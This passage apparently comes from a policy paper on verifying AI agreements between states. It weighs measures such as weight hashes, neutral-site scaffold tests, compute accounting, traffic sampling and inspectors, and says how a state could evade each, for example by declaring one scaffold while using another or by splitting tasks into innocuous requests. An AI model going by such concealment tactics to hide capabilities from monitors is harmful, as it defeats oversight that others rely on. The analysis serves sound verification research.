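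Effects in the world, such as a sophisticated break-in that an agency traces to a rival's AI system, show only the minimum that the system can do. The absence of break-ins could mean that the system isn't capable of them, or that the rival is saving it for a war.

The small size of scaffolds helps spies as well as cheats, since a spy who couldn't carry out terabytes of weights could copy a scaffold in seconds. If the evaluator already has the rival's weights, it can test them with the stolen scaffold, which removes much of the uncertainty about S. The rival might still have a better scaffold.

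### What the inspected state would give away

The table shows which parts of the system each measure could limit, what the inspected state would have to reveal, and how a small scaffold affects the result.

| Measure | What it limits | What the state reveals | Effect of a small scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights in an enclave | none of S, T, A or B; only shows which model ran | a hash and details of the hardware | none, since the hash doesn't cover it |
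| Hash of the scaffold, with a test in a neutral data centre | S and T, and A if the state brings its archive | hashes, scores, and files that only approved programs can read | the state can declare one and use another |
| Compute accounting | total B, but hardly B for one task | number, location and use of its chips | a better scaffold gets more from the unexplained share |
| Inference plans and sampled traffic | B for each request; S, T and A in part | samples of its prompts, outputs and retrieved documents, for checks in a secure facility | it can divide a task into ordinary-looking requests |
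| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | S, T and A, if someone talks | access to sites and staff | only a few people need to know |
| Intelligence | potentially any of them, but unpredictably | nothing willingly | easy to hide, but also easy to steal |

The measures that reveal most about S and A also require the state to disclose the most secrets. Harack and colleagues warn that even a test in a sealed facility can become a form of spying. For example, an evaluator could check whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern and learn something about how to evade the model. The state would therefore want to inspect the tests before running them, but seeing them in advance would make it easier to cheat. The problem is worse for an archive of undisclosed software flaws, because a score on a well-chosen set of programs could reveal which flaws the state knows about.

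Combining measures reduces the chance that a violation escapes all of them. In one of Harack and colleagues' examples, a state with a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another has a 1 percent chance of evading both. This assumes the checks fail independently, but power meters and network taps at the same declared data centre would both miss a scaffold that the state runs on secret chips elsewhere.

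States might accept disclosure more readily if it were delayed. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could deposit a hash of a sensitive algorithm immediately and publish the algorithm some years later, when it has lost most of its value. The hash would prove that the state hadn't altered the algorithm. This would also suit scaffolds, which go out of date quickly. An evaluator could run last year's secret scaffold on last year's weights and compare the result with the ceiling it had estimated at the time. A result above the ceiling would show that the evaluator's margin had been too small. Otherwise, the ceiling might still be too low, because the state could have kept its best scaffold out of the deposit.
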